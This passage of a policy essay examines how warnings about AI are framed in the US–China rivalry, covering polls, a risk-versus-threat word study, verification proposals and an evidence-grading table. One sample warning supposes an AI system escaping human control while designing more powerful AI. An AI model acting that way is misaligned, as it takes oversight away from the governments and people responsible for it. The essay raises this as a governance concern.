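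Recent polls show a similar pattern. In RAND's spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that only 22 per cent thought it not too important or not at all important for their country to lead. But when asked to choose, many people put safety first. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a similar result from a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which has a stake in the answer because it represents artists whose work AI threatens.

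These polls suggest that voters are not forcing American politicians to race. They do not show that voters would punish a politician who did.

### Threats and risks

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also studied the language of 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the news media. They labelled passages by subject and counted how often the labels occurred together. Passages about regulation overlapped with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. Passages about military uses overlapped with "adversary" 18 times. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" in the texts, which is not enough to explain the difference between 66 and 7.

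Two official documents on AI differ in how much they focus on regulation and military matters. In Biden's 2023 order, 20 per cent of the labels were for regulation and less than 2 per cent for military matters. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentioned China 696 times, about 3 per cent of the labels were for regulation and 11 per cent for military matters.

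Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should manage AI as a risk, because this leads to more cooperative and lasting policies. That may be right, but counting words cannot prove it. A commission on national security will write about adversaries whatever language outside experts use, so the differences may come from the institutions rather than the words. Risk language also did not make Biden's policy last, since Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

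### One warning, written twice

Suppose a researcher wants to warn that AI may soon do most of the work of designing more powerful AI. Here is one way to put it:

> China may soon have AI that can design better AI. If it gets there first, we may never catch up. America has to do whatever it takes to win.

Here is another:

> AI may soon design better AI faster than people can check it. If a system escaped control in America or China, it would endanger both countries. Each government should require outside tests before a company lets AI run this design work, and the two should warn each other at once if a system escapes control.

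Both versions describe the same ability, so they make AI sound about equally powerful. The first presents China as the danger and AI as the prize. It also describes the winner's lead as permanent, which experts dispute. An article in Lawfare points out that "race" implies a finish line, which AI competition does not have. An official who believes the first version has no reason to slow down after taking the lead, because China might still catch up.

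In the two-state game, the first version of the warning makes losing look worse and the rival seem more likely to race, while the second makes a disaster look worse. The first would push officials toward racing and the second toward restraint, even though real officials do not calculate payoffs.

The second version would be misleading if the researcher had good evidence that China was about to build such a system and left that out. Churchill was right to name Germany in the 1930s. An honest speaker can report how far a rival has got, where the information comes from and how uncertain it is, without claiming that the only answer is to win the race.

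### Proposals that both sides can check

If people warning about a technology call only for restraint, officials will wonder how they would know if the other side cheated. Many Americans who supported the nuclear freeze had this doubt about the Soviets. The ban on open-air nuclear tests largely avoided the problem because it needed no inspectors. Where inspections are needed, a detailed plan is not enough if the rival will not accept them, as the atomic scientists learned in 1946.

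The AI proposals that are easiest to check are modest. Outsiders can see whether a company has let evaluators in and whether those evaluators have published their findings. Governments could count the chips in very large data centres, although they would have to agree on how much else inspectors could see. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is much harder to check.

A country can adopt some rules without a rival's agreement. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that making companies report how they train and test powerful models is no more unusual than what governments already ask of drug makers and airlines. Such rules may also be more popular in the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of several countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were keener to put safety ahead of innovation. People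 in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese people preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese and American governments could pass similar laws at home and leave a treaty until later.

Speaking to both countries at once also has some precedent. Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev before the test ban, and Soviet scientists studied nuclear winter alongside Americans. In 2023 and 2024, Chinese and Western scientists signed joint statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice calling for international rules to prevent AI catastrophes. Nobody has shown that these statements changed policy in either country, but Chinese officials cannot easily dismiss them as an American plan to stay ahead.

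Calling for cooperation with a rival country can draw political attacks at home. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in Washington in spring 2026 to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. But by September, Bessent was leading the US side in talks with China on AI incidents.

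### How good is the evidence?

| Advice | Best evidence | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not claim without evidence that a rival is racing | The missile gap and the race against a German bomb | Officials had their own fears and other reasons to build | Fairly good |
| Propose limits that a rival can check | The test ban and the ozone treaty | Governments also had other reasons to agree | Fairly good |
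| Do not say that an attack would be easy | Zawahiri's memo | One document from a small group | Fair for terrorists, weak for states |
| Explain why arming makes cooperation harder | GovAI's experiment | One old survey of the public | Fair to weak |
| Talk about jobs and children | Trippenbach and colleagues' message test | Measured preferences, not actions or policy | Fair for mobilising people, none on racing |
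| Address both rivals | Cousins and the nuclear winter scientists | Hard to separate from other causes | Weak |
| Talk of risks, not threats | Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells' 25 texts | Did not measure results | Weak |
| Keep quiet about AI's general dangers | Bostrom's reasoning | Governments and companies already know | Very weak |

None of the survey research tested the people who would approve a crash programme. In a more useful experiment, researchers would give congressional staff and defence officials the same warning about AI, with or without a passage on China, and with or without a proposed agreement that both countries could verify. They would then ask participants how they would spend a fixed budget and what agreement they would accept.
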